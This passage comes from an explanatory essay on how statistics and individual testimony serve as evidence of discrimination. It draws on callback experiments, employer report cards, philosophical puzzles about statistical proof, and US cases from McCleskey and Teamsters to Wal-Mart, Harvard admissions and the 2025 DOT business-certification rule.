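A rejection can also be called discriminatory when the applicant would not have got a callback under any name. Suppose that 35% of employers throw away every application with a disfavoured name, unread, and the rest treat everyone alike. The callback rate for disfavoured names is then 65% of 10%, or 6.5%, as in the experiment. Of every 100 applications with disfavoured names, 93.5 are rejected, 35 of them unread. Those 35 make up 37% of the rejections, ten times the share in which an applicant lost a callback because of their name, since most of the 35 would have failed on a fair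 reading. Kline and Walters (2019) make a similar point about their data in *Audits as Evidence*. Many of the employers probably discriminate but did not harm any of the fictitious applicants, who would not have heard back under any name.

Evidence about the particular case can change these figures a lot. Before any such evidence, the odds that her name is why she got no callback are 3.5 to 90, a probability of 3.7%. Suppose she learns that the recruiter had complained about names like hers, and that such a complaint is 50 times as likely if her name was the reason as if it wasn't. The odds become 175 to 90, a probability of 66%. If the complaint were only twice as likely, the probability would rise to 7%. If she learns instead that the job required a licence she doesn't have, the probability falls almost to zero.

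### How callbacks can expose a single employer

The 3.7% is an average over all employers, who may differ greatly. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters developed a way to estimate how likely an employer is to be discriminating in hiring for a particular job, and applied it to three correspondence experiments.

Kline and Walters assume that each job has two callback rates, one for each group, and that each application is an independent draw at its group's rate, like the toss of a weighted coin. They count a job as discriminatory if its two rates differ. The draws would not be independent if, say, employers stopped reading once they had found two good candidates. Kline and Walters looked for signs of this in an experiment in Mexico City that had recorded the order of the applications, and found none.

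No job received enough applications to show its own callback rates. Four applications aren't enough to tell an employer who never calls Black applicants from one who happened not to call two of them. But the frequency of each pattern of callbacks across thousands of jobs shows how much the rates vary from job to job. In the experiment of 2001 and 2002, the gap averaged 3.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation between jobs of 8.2 points. In the two experiments with more varied or larger sets of applications, Kline and Walters could also estimate the shape of the distribution, from which they concluded that discrimination is slight at most jobs and heavy at a few.

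The last step is Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence about one job with what is known about jobs in general. For some jobs in the 2001–2002 experiment, the employer received two applications with White-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and called back only the two White ones. Four applicants make six possible pairs, so a fair employer who calls two will pick both White ones one time in six. In the data, employers picked both White ones for 34% of the jobs where they called two applicants.

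Bayes' rule also needs the share of these jobs that are fair. The opposite pattern sets a limit. A fair employer would call only the two Black applicants one time in six as well, but the estimates imply that only about 10% of these jobs did. Fair jobs can therefore make up at most about 62% of the total, since a larger number would have produced more of these callbacks. A sharper calculation, which also uses jobs that called one, three or four applicants, lowers the limit to 56%. The probability that the job is fair is then at most

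(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 0.27

At least 73% of such jobs therefore discriminate (72% before rounding). A conventional significance test on one such job would give a p-value of 1/6, which is far from significant. The test uses only the four applications, while Bayes' rule also uses the fact that many jobs of this kind discriminate.

In a 2015 experiment, John Nunley and colleagues sent applications from recent graduates to 2,305 jobs. From the callbacks, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85% of the jobs that called both White applicants and neither Black one discriminated against Black applicants.

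They also fitted a simpler model, in which a job either treats the races equally or discriminates to a fixed degree. About 17% of jobs fell into the discriminating group, where a White applicant's odds of a callback were more than 50 times a Black applicant's. At such a job, an applicant with a 50% chance of a callback under a White-sounding name would have had less than a 2% chance under a Black-sounding name.

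In this model, however, only 62% of jobs that called both White applicants and neither Black one discriminate, which is below the minimum of 85%, so the two figures can't both be right. The minimum makes few assumptions about how jobs differ but relies on estimated frequencies of rare patterns, while the two-type model's assumptions smooth out those frequencies. Technical choices also affect such minimums. In the supplement to *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) estimate that the minimum share of jobs in the Nunley experiment that treat the races differently, in either direction, ranges from 27% to 41% depending on how finely the calculation divides the possible callback rates. A regulator should therefore treat 85% as strong grounds for suspicion, not as a measured error rate.

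The Mexico City experiment sent eight applications to each of 799 jobs, four from men and four from women. Women received more callbacks on average, but Kline and Walters found that at least 6% of jobs discriminated against women, while at least 14% discriminated against men. Among jobs that called back all four women and no men, at least 97% discriminated against men. Among jobs that called back all four men and no women, at least 88% discriminated against women.

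### Catching a few discriminators and missing most

Kline and Walters then asked how well a regulator could find discriminating jobs by sending ten applications to each job, five from each race, and investigating only if the probability of discrimination was at least 80%. Under the two-type model, the regulator would catch about 7.5% of the discriminating jobs and investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. If the White applicants had weaker résumés than the Black ones, the share caught would rise to almost 10%.

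Among 1,000 jobs, 170 of which discriminate, the regulator would flag about 13 that discriminate and at most 2 that don't. A flag is therefore reliable evidence of discrimination, but a pass is only weak evidence of fairness. Of the roughly 985 jobs that pass, about 157 (16%) discriminate, compared with 17% of all 1,000.

Kline and Walters show that when discrimination is rare, a regulator who relied on significance tests would mostly accuse innocent employers. Suppose that employers discriminate in filling 100 of 10,000 jobs, and that a test at the 5% level catches all 100. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 fair jobs, so 83% of the accusations would be false.

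These estimates also imply that people in the same group can easily have opposite experiences and report them honestly. If hiring is discriminatory for 17% of jobs and a Black graduate applies to five, there is a 39% chance that the graduate faces no discrimination and a 20% chance that the graduate faces it at least twice.

### Grades for named employers

In April 2024, Kline, Rose and Walters published the names of the 108 large US companies in their experiment. Their paper, *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the companies on how much more often they contacted applicants with White-sounding names than those with Black-sounding names.

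The grades combine each firm's own result with the results of other firms, a form of partial pooling. The researchers counted a wrong ranking of two firms as four times as bad as a correct ranking was good, so for any single pair they would rank one firm above the other only if they were at least 80% sure. Most firms ended up tied. Two firms, Genuine Parts and AutoNation, received the worst of three grades, and 14 received the best. The estimated gap averaged 24% for the worst grade and 3% for the best.

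The two lowest-graded firms had larger gaps. According to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, AutoNation contacted presumed White applicants 43% more often than presumed Black ones, and Genuine Parts did so 33% more often. These are the raw results, before pooling moves them towards the average. AutoNation had the largest raw gap, but Genuine Parts ranked as more biased because its result was more precise. Genuine Parts said it was always evaluating its practices to ensure inclusivity, and AutoNation didn't respond.

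Kline and colleagues found that industry explained more than half of the variation between firms, so they made a second report card that took industry into account. It has four grades, puts nine firms in the worst one, and should rank firms more accurately on average. In the experiment, Disney contacted applicants with Black-sounding names somewhat more often than those with White-sounding ones, though with a wide margin of error. Its grade still fell from the middle one to the worst, because most of the Disney jobs were in shops and other retailers in its category had large gaps in favour of White names. The researchers acknowledge that using industry can make predictions worse for firms that are unlike the rest of their industry.

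Disney's grade was in effect based on the results of similar shop chains. This is reasonable as a forecast, because a noisy result for one chain is weaker evidence than clear results for several like it, but it is much harder to defend as a public verdict on Disney.

The report card also assumes that no firm favours Black applicants over White ones, so it could not grade any firm as biased against White applicants. The raw results of 21 firms did favour Black applicants, though chance could account for all of them. (The separate grades for sex allow for bias in both directions. Four firms strongly favoured men and four strongly favoured women, with little preference at the rest.) The applications went out between 2019 and 2021, so a firm may have changed its hiring by the time the grades appeared. All of them were for entry-level jobs. St Fleur, a career coach who works mainly with women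 of colour, told Michigan Public (2024) that she had seen the same problem all the way up to senior executives, but an experiment of this kind can't test that.

The researchers warn that the grades are not a legal assessment of whether any company broke the law. They suggest that agencies could use them to decide where to investigate, and that customers and employees might react to them without waiting for a regulator. The second use gives a wrongly graded firm less protection, because an investigation can clear the firm, but customers who leave over the grade seldom reconsider.

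### Can statistics alone justify a verdict?

Philosophers and legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a high probability is enough to hold one person responsible. *The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) describes a rodeo where 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 paid for admission. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more probable than not, so the organizers should apparently win. But the same evidence would let them win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid, and most people find that outcome unjust.

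Even a high probability can seem an inadequate basis for a verdict. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes two men who independently fire at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five. A single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%, yet convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong.

Thomson suggests that group figures lack a causal connection to the fact in dispute. In another of her cases, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab company. That proportion has no causal connection to which taxi caused the accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. The testimony, even from an unreliable witness,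 and the party would each be what lawyers call individualized evidence.

Statistics, like testimony, can be individualized evidence. Thomson gives the example of a man who says an organization refused to hire him because of his race, and who shows that its workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the workforce and the refusal, so the statistics qualify. By this standard, an employer's own record of callbacks can support a rejected applicant's claim, while national callback rates don't connect her claim to that employer in particular. Even an employer's own figures could mislead, since its workforce may be unrepresentative because of who applied.

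Enoch, Spectre and Fisher offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). In their example, a bus causes harm, and the evidence against the Blue Bus company is either a 70% reliable witness who identifies the bus as one of theirs or the company's 70% share of local buses. The probabilities are equal, but courts accept the witness and usually reject the market share. Enoch and his coauthors argue that the difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

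Someone who concludes from the national callback gap that every rejection is discriminatory would blame this employer even if it had been fair, so their belief is insensitive to the facts of the case. Sending the employer ten matched applications or inspecting its files would probably give different results for a fair employer than for one that discriminates.

Enoch and colleagues object to purely statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. The threat of a penalty encourages good behaviour only if behaving well makes the penalty less likely. If a court fined car dealers because of their industry's average, a dealer who stopped discriminating would pay nearly the same fine as one who didn't. Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children, either one that convicts only on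 evidence that gives knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people, and say that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers whether statistics only make the risk of error more obvious. An explicit 4% chance that the defendant is innocent looks troubling, but a conviction based on an eyewitness may carry a greater risk that nobody has calculated. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that real trials, unlike the rodeo example, don't start with an arbitrary person and ask whether that person has done something wrong. Smiciklas denies that US law has any general aversion to statistical proof, and argues that even purely statistical evidence can support a verdict if it is reliable. In 1980, for instance, a Michigan court accepted a case against the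 rental company Hertz based on the fact that it owned 90% of the yellow trucks carrying its logo.

Others accept that something is missing from statistical evidence but disagree about what. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety, which requires roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

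The philosophical question of whether statistics alone can prove an individual claim of discrimination arises only when they make the claim more probable than not, without any evidence about the particular decision. For most claims, they don't. National callback figures, for example, fall short of that threshold for a typical applicant, so her claim would fail if it rested on them alone.

### McCleskey v. Kemp

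The US Supreme Court faced that question in a death penalty case. In 1978 Warren McCleskey, a Black man, took part in an Atlanta furniture shop robbery in which a White police officer was shot dead. A jury convicted McCleskey of murder and he was sentenced to death. He argued that race had influenced the sentence, citing a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia in the 1970s.

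The table gives the share of defendants who received a death sentence.

| | White victim | Black victim | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| All defendants | 11% | 1% | 5% |

Black defendants received death sentences less often overall than White defendants, because most of them were accused of killing Black people, and courts rarely imposed death sentences in those cases. After allowing for 39 other factors, Baldus and his colleagues estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White. The defendant's race made much less difference.

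In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) the Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. The trial judge had found serious faults in the statistical study of Georgia death sentences. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, assumed the study was sound but held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court had let people use statistics to prove discrimination in hiring and in the selection of jury pools, but Powell thought those cases were different because they involved fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant factors, and the employer or official could explain the figures. The Georgia data combined the decisions of many prosecutors and juries, and a court can't call jurors to explain a verdict. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, Powell wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that someone had abused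 it. He also feared that accepting McCleskey's argument would open every kind of sentence to similar challenges.

Justice Brennan's dissent used the same calculation as the one for the rejected applicant. Among cases about as serious as McCleskey's, the death sentence rate was 34% when the victim was White and 14% when the victim was Black. So 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death for killing a White person in such cases, or 59%, would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. Brennan argued that the Constitution forbade a serious risk that race had affected a death sentence, whether or not McCleskey could prove that it had affected his.

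The 59% is far above the applicant's 3.7% because race more than doubled the rate of the outcome McCleskey complained of. If the study was right, and no one was harsher when the victim was Black, McCleskey would more likely than not have avoided a death sentence had the officer been Black. But the 59% is an average for a band of similar cases, and it would have been the same whatever had influenced his own jury.

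Justice Blackmun's dissent compared McCleskey with others charged with killing a police officer in the same county between 1973 and 1979. Of the 17 people charged, only McCleskey was sentenced to death. Only one of the others reached a sentencing hearing, and he received a life sentence for killing a Black officer. Because the same prosecutor's office handled these cases, the comparison is more like Thomson's individualized evidence, but two hearings are too few to show a pattern.

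The usual worry about statistical evidence also applies less well to McCleskey than to the rodeo. Cohen's organizers want to use a statistic to make someone pay who may owe nothing, while McCleskey wanted to use one to avoid a punishment. If a court spared all 34 defendants, 14 who would have been sentenced to death regardless of their victims' race would receive a lighter sentence, but if it executed all 34, 20 would die because of their victims' race. A court can consistently refuse both to punish on statistics alone and to carry out a punishment that statistics have put in doubt.

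Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. Powell, by then retired, told his biographer that he would change his vote in the case if he could. He had suggested in his opinion that such arguments were best put to legislatures, and some legislatures have acted on them. North Carolina passed a law in 2009 that let defendants use statistics of this kind, then repealed it in 2013, and California passed a law with a similar purpose in 2020.

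### The same inference applied to applicants

Economists call it statistical discrimination when employers judge an applicant partly by the average of a group the applicant belongs to, because they lack better information about that person. The employers may have no hostility toward the group, and the average may be accurate.

Suppose that skill averages 50 points in group A and 54 in group B, with a standard deviation of 8 in each. Employers see only a test score, which deserves a weight of 0.6, with the other 0.4 going to the group average. If an applicant from each group scores 60, the best estimates are

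0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 for the applicant from A

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 54 = 57.6 for the applicant from B

When two such applicants tie on the test, the small difference in group averages leads an employer who always hires the person with the higher estimate to choose B every time. But the remaining uncertainty is so large that the applicant from A is actually better 41% of the time.

The same formula moved the estimate for Disney towards the average for retailers. No US law forbids a researcher to judge a company by its industry in this way, but, as Kline and Walters explain, the law on disparate treatment forbids statistical discrimination just as it forbids animus.

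There are good reasons to treat these two uses of group figures differently, but the idea that group figures are irrelevant to individuals isn't one of them, because it would rule out both. One reason is that a regulator who suspects a firm because of its industry can check by sending more applications or reading its files, and can drop the matter if they show nothing. An employer who rejects someone because of a group average almost never finds out how that person would have performed, so any mistake goes uncorrected.

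Judging applicants by their group's average also concentrates the errors on the same people. If most employers use the same average to break ties, an able member of group A loses at one firm after another. The average may itself result from earlier discrimination, such as worse schools or denied promotions. And if employers discount what members of group A achieve, those members have less reason to invest in skills, which can keep the average low. This is the incentive argument of Enoch and colleagues applied to hiring. The same argument is a reason not to penalize a reformed car dealer for the conduct of other dealers.

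These reasons apply to people accused of discriminating as well as to people looking for work. Suppose that male managers at some firm rate women lower, on average, than female managers do, and a woman concludes that her male manager marked her down because he is a man. She has judged him by the average for his sex, just as an employer does when expecting a young woman to leave because women her age leave more often. The average may justify checking his ratings against someone else's. But if she reports him as biased on that basis alone, he has the same complaint against her that the young woman has against the employer.

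## What individual cases add to statistics

A single case can sometimes answer questions about discrimination that even good data on rates leave open. In 1982 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse considered 88 people for partnership, and Ann Hopkins was the only woman among them. The firm admitted 47, rejected 21 and put 20, including Hopkins, on hold for a year.

These numbers are weak evidence of discrimination. If the partners ignored sex, the one woman had a 47% chance (41 in 88) of missing out. A policy of never admitting women would have made her result only about twice as likely. The partners' remarks were much stronger evidence. The partner responsible for explaining the decision to Hopkins advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely, and to wear make-up and jewellery. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted such remarks as evidence that her sex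 had played a part.

The remarks also showed how the harm happened. In written comments on the candidates, some partners criticized Hopkins for behaviour they might have accepted in a man. A firm that knows this can tell its partners to disregard such comments. A callback gap gives an employer less guidance, because it doesn't show whether recruiters throw applications away unread or read them and worry about how customers will react. Hiding applicants' names would stop recruiters from throwing applications away unread, but a recruiter who worries about customers could still reject the applicant at the interview.

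Someone has to notice a kind of treatment before anyone can count it. In the early 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at a Cornell University physics laboratory because of a professor's repeated sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only say that she had left for personal reasons, and the state turned her down. In 1975 a group of women who had taken up her case found that they had all had similar experiences, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment". The group was not a representative sample, so their stories could not show how common harassment was, but once it had a name, researchers could ask about it in surveys.

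A case can also show that a table uses the wrong categories. Martin Marietta hired women at least as often as men, so a table with one column for each sex would not have revealed its rule against hiring mothers of small children. Ida Phillips learned of the rule when she applied for a job there.

Individual accounts may be the only evidence about a very small group, especially where agencies withhold its figures. Suppose a company employs two Native American engineers and pays both less than their colleagues. Chance could easily produce that gap. But an investigator who interviews both engineers has covered the whole group, so sampling error doesn't affect the findings about what happened to them. The investigator still has to find out why it happened, and can't assume that other companies treat Native American engineers the same way.

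### Testimonial injustice

People learn little from individual accounts if they disbelieve the accurate ones. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice about a speaker's social group leads a hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a White jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

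Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A hearer should believe a speaker as much as the evidence of the speaker's competence and honesty supports.
2. Hearers usually have to judge this quickly, so they rely on stereotypes. Some stereotypes are accurate enough to help.
3. Others are prejudices, which portray a group as less competent or honest than it is and survive evidence to the contrary.
4. A hearer influenced by such a prejudice will believe some speakers less than the evidence supports.
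5. This wrongs the speaker as a source of knowledge, and the hearer misses something true.

Investigators' biases about whom to believe also affect statistics. Suppose 100 men and 100 women at a firm make true complaints of the same kind. Investigators uphold 70 of the men's complaints and 50 of the women's, because they find men more believable. In the firm's records, women's complaints will fail more often, and the next investigator may treat this as a reason to doubt women. If investigators instead find it hard to believe that women harass men, men's complaints will fail more often, and the records may wrongly seem a reason to doubt men.

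Fricker asks hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice to raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice, or to suspend judgement if they can't tell. She doesn't conclude that people should believe every complaint. The correction is hard to make, because nobody can observe what they would have thought without a prejudice. A hearer who corrects too much gives the speaker too much credibility, which is unfair to the person accused.

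Several federal appeals courts used to require members of majority groups to meet an additional burden when they alleged discrimination. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had given a promotion she wanted to a lesbian and her own job to a gay man. In her case, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the additional burden in 2025, holding that Title VII protects every individual alike. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the ruling in its 2026 opinion on the hiring guidelines.

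The old rule may not have come from prejudice, since if employers discriminate against majority groups less often, a claim from a member of one starts with a lower probability of being true. But strong evidence can outweigh that, and a fixed extra requirement could defeat a plaintiff whose evidence would have been enough for a plaintiff from another group.

### The standpoint argument

In the 1980s feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, argued that people at a disadvantage can be better placed than others to understand how society treats them. They adapted the idea from Marxist writing about workers. Applied to a workplace, the argument goes like this:

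1. People's social positions affect what happens to them, and so what evidence they have.
2. People with little power in an institution have to learn how those above them really behave, because their jobs may depend on it. Those above them have less need to understand the people below.
3. The less powerful therefore have evidence about the institution that the more powerful lack.
4. They can turn this evidence into knowledge by comparing their experiences and examining them critically. Belonging to the group is not enough.
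5. Research on the institution should therefore start from their accounts.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in White households. They saw their employers' private behaviour, which few other outsiders saw.

The main objection is that people can know what they experienced without knowing what caused it or how common it is. A woman whose manager interrupts her knows what he said and how it felt. To know whether he would have interrupted a man, she would have to know how he treats men, and to know how common this is, she would need information about managers she has never met. The students in the scar experiment knew how the conversation had seemed to them, but wrongly believed they had a scar. People in the same position also disagree, and the argument provides no way to choose between two women who give opposite accounts of the same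 firm.

Defenders can reply that the fourth step already allows for this. By comparing their stories, the women at Cornell learned something none of them could have learned alone. Alison Wylie, a philosopher who defends standpoint theory, treats it as an open question in each case whether a group's position gives it better evidence.

An experience can also include evidence of its cause. The Roma men in Romania were pointed to the sign that explained why they were refused, and a payroll clerk sees what everyone earns. But the clerk's advantage comes from the job, so a clerk of any race or sex would have it. Similarly, men on a mostly female nursing staff may notice things about their hospital that its female managers miss.

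Defenders can add that the objection applies equally to managers. A manager who says he has never discriminated is an authority on what he remembers intending, but not on how he would have treated the same employee if she had been a man.

These replies support a weaker conclusion than some versions of the standpoint argument do. They give researchers good reason to start with the accounts of people who may have suffered discrimination, because those people are likely to know where to look, but not to accept their explanations without checking them.

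### How testimony and figures worked together in Teamsters

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) is the standard example of a court using both kinds of evidence. The federal government accused a trucking company, T.I.M.E.-D.C., of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of long-distance driving jobs, known as line driving, which paid better than local driving or servicing trucks. The opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, gives the company's workforce in March 1971, and the last column and last row are calculated from those figures.

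| | Employees | Line drivers | Share who were line drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 314 | 8 | 2.5% |
| Spanish-surnamed | 257 | 5 | 1.9% |
| Everyone else | 5,901 | 1,815 | 31% |

The company had hired all eight of its Black line drivers after the litigation began. It had not regularly employed any Black line driver before 1969, apart from one man in Chicago in the 1950s.

The company argued that statistics alone can never prove a pattern of discrimination. It also said that its line drivers had been nearly all White when Title VII took effect in 1965, and that it had had little turnover since. The Court said the second argument would have been forceful if the company had hired almost nobody after that date, but it had hired many line drivers, almost all of them White.

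A gap between 2.5% and 31% is far too large to be chance, but the table doesn't show how it arose. Long-distance driving takes people away from home, and the same numbers would appear if Black employees had preferred local work. The government therefore also presented witnesses, who described more than 40 specific incidents. The trial court found from their testimony that the company had ignored qualified applicants who asked for line-driving jobs, misled them about the requirements, or considered them on different terms from White applicants. Employees who asked to transfer had similar trouble.

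The Supreme Court said that the witnesses "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life", but they also added information by showing that Black and Spanish-surnamed workers had asked for the jobs and had not got them. The employment figures in the table, in turn, made it very unlikely that these forty stories, from a company of 6,472 people, were a selection of unusual cases.

Even together, the two kinds of evidence didn't show which workers the company had harmed. The trial court had strong individual evidence for 30 people, weaker evidence for four, and no evidence either way for more than 300 others. The Supreme Court decided that once the government had proved a pattern of discrimination, courts should presume that everyone in the two groups who had applied for a line-driving job since Title VII took effect was a victim. The company could rebut this for a particular person by showing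 that it had rejected them for a reason other than discrimination.

Workers who had never applied could also qualify, because people who know that an employer will reject them may not bother to apply. But the government had to prove that each of these workers would have applied if the company had not discriminated.

How often this presumption is right depends on how easily favoured applicants got the job, as with any inference from a group's rate. If the company accepted only 10% of equally qualified White applicants, most of the Black applicants it refused would have failed anyway, and the presumption would usually lead to the wrong result unless the company could disprove it case by case. It still makes sense to put that burden on the company, because it has the files and knows more than a rejected driver about why it refused him.

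### Wal-Mart and 120 accounts

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court considered whether about 1.5 million current and former female employees could sue Wal-Mart together. The plaintiffs said the company gave local managers wide discretion over pay and promotion, and that the managers used it to favour men. Women held about 70% of hourly jobs in its stores but only 33% of management jobs. They also submitted about 120 sworn accounts of discrimination.

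In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the women suing didn't have enough in common to sue as one class. Justice Scalia compared their accounts of discrimination with those in *Teamsters*, where the class had about 334 people and the plaintiffs presented roughly one account for every eight of them. The Wal-Mart plaintiffs presented one for every 12,500. Their accounts concerned only 235 of 3,400 stores, and none came from 14 of the states. When the claim is that a whole company discriminates, he wrote, a few anecdotes chosen from millions of decisions "prove nothing at all".

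The ratio of accounts to class members would be the wrong test for a random sample. If researchers had interviewed 120 women drawn at random and half had described discrimination, the share among all 1.5 million class members would probably be within 9 percentage points of half. The margin of error would be almost the same for a class of 5,000.

The plaintiffs did not choose their witnesses at random, so the accounts can only set a minimum for the rate of discrimination. That minimum depends on the ratio of accounts to class members. If each account came from a different member of the class, the accounts in *Teamsters* showed that at least 12% of the class had suffered discrimination, and the accounts against Wal-Mart showed this for at least 0.008%. Neither number is an estimate of the true rate, which in the Wal-Mart case could be almost anything above that minimum.

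Another difficulty was that managers at the 3,400 stores made their decisions separately, so an account from a store in Texas is weak evidence about one in Ohio. The majority made the same objection to the plaintiffs' statistics, since a few stores with large gaps could account for a pay gap across a whole region.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in part, thought the managers were less independent than this suggests. They worked within one company culture, and there was evidence that senior managers called female employees "little Janie Qs". In her view, the policy of letting managers decide without clear standards was a practice that all the women had in common. The individual accounts were most useful for showing such a connection. They could not show how often managers discriminated, but several accounts of the same words or habits in distant stores would be evidence of a shared cause.

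All nine justices rejected a plan for awarding back pay. The lower court had suggested examining a sample of claims, finding what share were valid, and applying that share and the average award to the whole class. If 20% of sampled claims were valid and worth $5,000 each, Wal-Mart would owe the 1.5 million women $1.5 billion. The total could be about right, but Wal-Mart would lose its chance to contest each claim.

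In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court said the company was entitled to individual hearings, as in *Teamsters*. If each of the roughly 1.5 million women in the class had a one-hour hearing, 100 judges each working 2,000 hours a year would need seven and a half years. The ruling didn't decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, and some of the women later sued alone or in smaller groups.

### Harvard's admissions

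The case against Harvard was unusual in having a great deal of statistical evidence and almost no individual evidence. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to the use of race in admissions, sued in 2014, alleging among other things that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants. After a trial, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She noted that the plaintiff had not presented any admissions file that reflected hostility to Asian Americans, or identified any particular Asian American applicant who would have got in but for an unfairly low rating.

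If no one can identify a wrongly rejected applicant, that is only weak evidence that a college is fair. Suppose a college would admit 6% of a group if it treated them fairly but actually admits 5%. Only one of every 95 rejected applicants would have got in under fair treatment, and that one would look much like many of the others. With enough applications, a plaintiff could prove the gap without being able to name anyone who was wrongly rejected.

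The absence of any sign of hostility is somewhat more informative. If admissions officers had disliked Asian American applicants, the files that the plaintiff examined might have contained a remark showing it. Burroughs also found the officers credible when they denied discriminating. But neither their testimony nor the files could rule out a slight bias that the officers had not noticed.

The two sides' economists analysed the same data and disagreed about which applicants to include. Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiff, left out recruited athletes, children of graduates or staff, and applicants on a list kept by the dean. These were about 5% of applicants but about 30% of those admitted. He argued that Harvard handled them differently and that including them would hide how it treated everyone else. David Card, for Harvard, included them because they competed for places in the same class.

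An invented college shows why this matters. It receives 10,000 applications from one group.

| Applicants from the group | Number | Admitted under fair treatment | Actually admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 475 | 380 |
| Special | 500 | 200 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 675 | 630 |

Ordinary applicants lose 20% of their places, but the group as a whole loses only 7%. Leaving out the special applicants is reasonable if the claim is that the college penalizes ordinary ones, but it is cherry-picking if the claim is about the whole group. The case of the workers over fifty at Pittsburgh Glass Works raised the same difficulty.

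The economists also disagreed about the personal rating, a score for qualities such as kindness and courage. Harvard's staff gave Asian American applicants lower personal ratings on average than White ones. Arcidiacono left the rating out of his main model because he thought bias had influenced it, which would make it a mediator. Card included it because he considered it information about applicants that Harvard legitimately used. With the rating, Card's model showed no significant penalty for Asian Americans, and without it, the model showed a small but significant one. Burroughs thought recommendations from teachers and counsellors might explain part of the difference in ratings. She concluded that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated, and an appeal court agreed in 2020.

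The Supreme Court reversed the outcome in 2023 without choosing between the economists. It held, by six votes to two in Harvard's case, that the way Harvard considered race was unlawful. Harvard openly gave some applicants an advantage for their race, so the Court did not need to infer this from statistics. The Court cited a finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%, but that figure compares Harvard's policy with one that ignores race. The majority did not decide whether Harvard had also held Asian Americans to a higher standard than White applicants. Citing the ruling as proof that it did, or the trial judge's findings as proof that it didn't, claims too much.

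The Court also criticized the universities' racial categories. For instance, grouping all Asian students together hid whether South Asian or East Asian students were well represented. The Court said colleges must judge each applicant as an individual, even when they read what applicants write about race.

### From presumptions to personal narratives

The federal government has since moved further towards individual evidence. The Department of Transportation's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Program and Disadvantaged Business Enterprise in Airport Concessions Program* (2025) changed a scheme that helps small firms win work on federally funded projects. To qualify, an owner must be socially and economically disadvantaged. Congress had told the department to presume that women and members of certain racial and ethnic groups met this requirement, while other owners had to prove that they did.

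In 2024 a federal court in Kentucky found the presumptions probably unconstitutional and temporarily blocked their use on contracts for which the two plaintiffs bid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT Interim Final Rule on DBE Program* (2025), the court wanted specific evidence of intentional discrimination against each group, not just evidence of discrimination in society generally. The new rule, which took effect in October 2025, requires every owner to make the same individual showing. State transport officials estimated that they would have to review personal narratives from about 53,500 firms.

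The presumption of disadvantage made errors that a narrative can avoid. It counted a successful woman who had never met an obstacle as disadvantaged, and gave no such help to a White man who had grown up poor. But narratives have the same problems as other individual testimony. An owner knows that a bank refused a loan, but seldom why, and owners who write well or can pay for help will sound more convincing. Reviewers in different states may also disagree about whom to believe.

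One way to check the reviewers would be to compare how often they accept owners from each group. The rule makes this harder, because states no longer have to report their certifications by sex and ethnicity or collect the race and sex of the owners who bid. The department regards the certification figures as unnecessary now that everyone has to meet the same requirement. But reviewers may still apply it unequally, and without figures nobody could tell whether they had become biased against women or against White men.

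### The retreat from disparate impact

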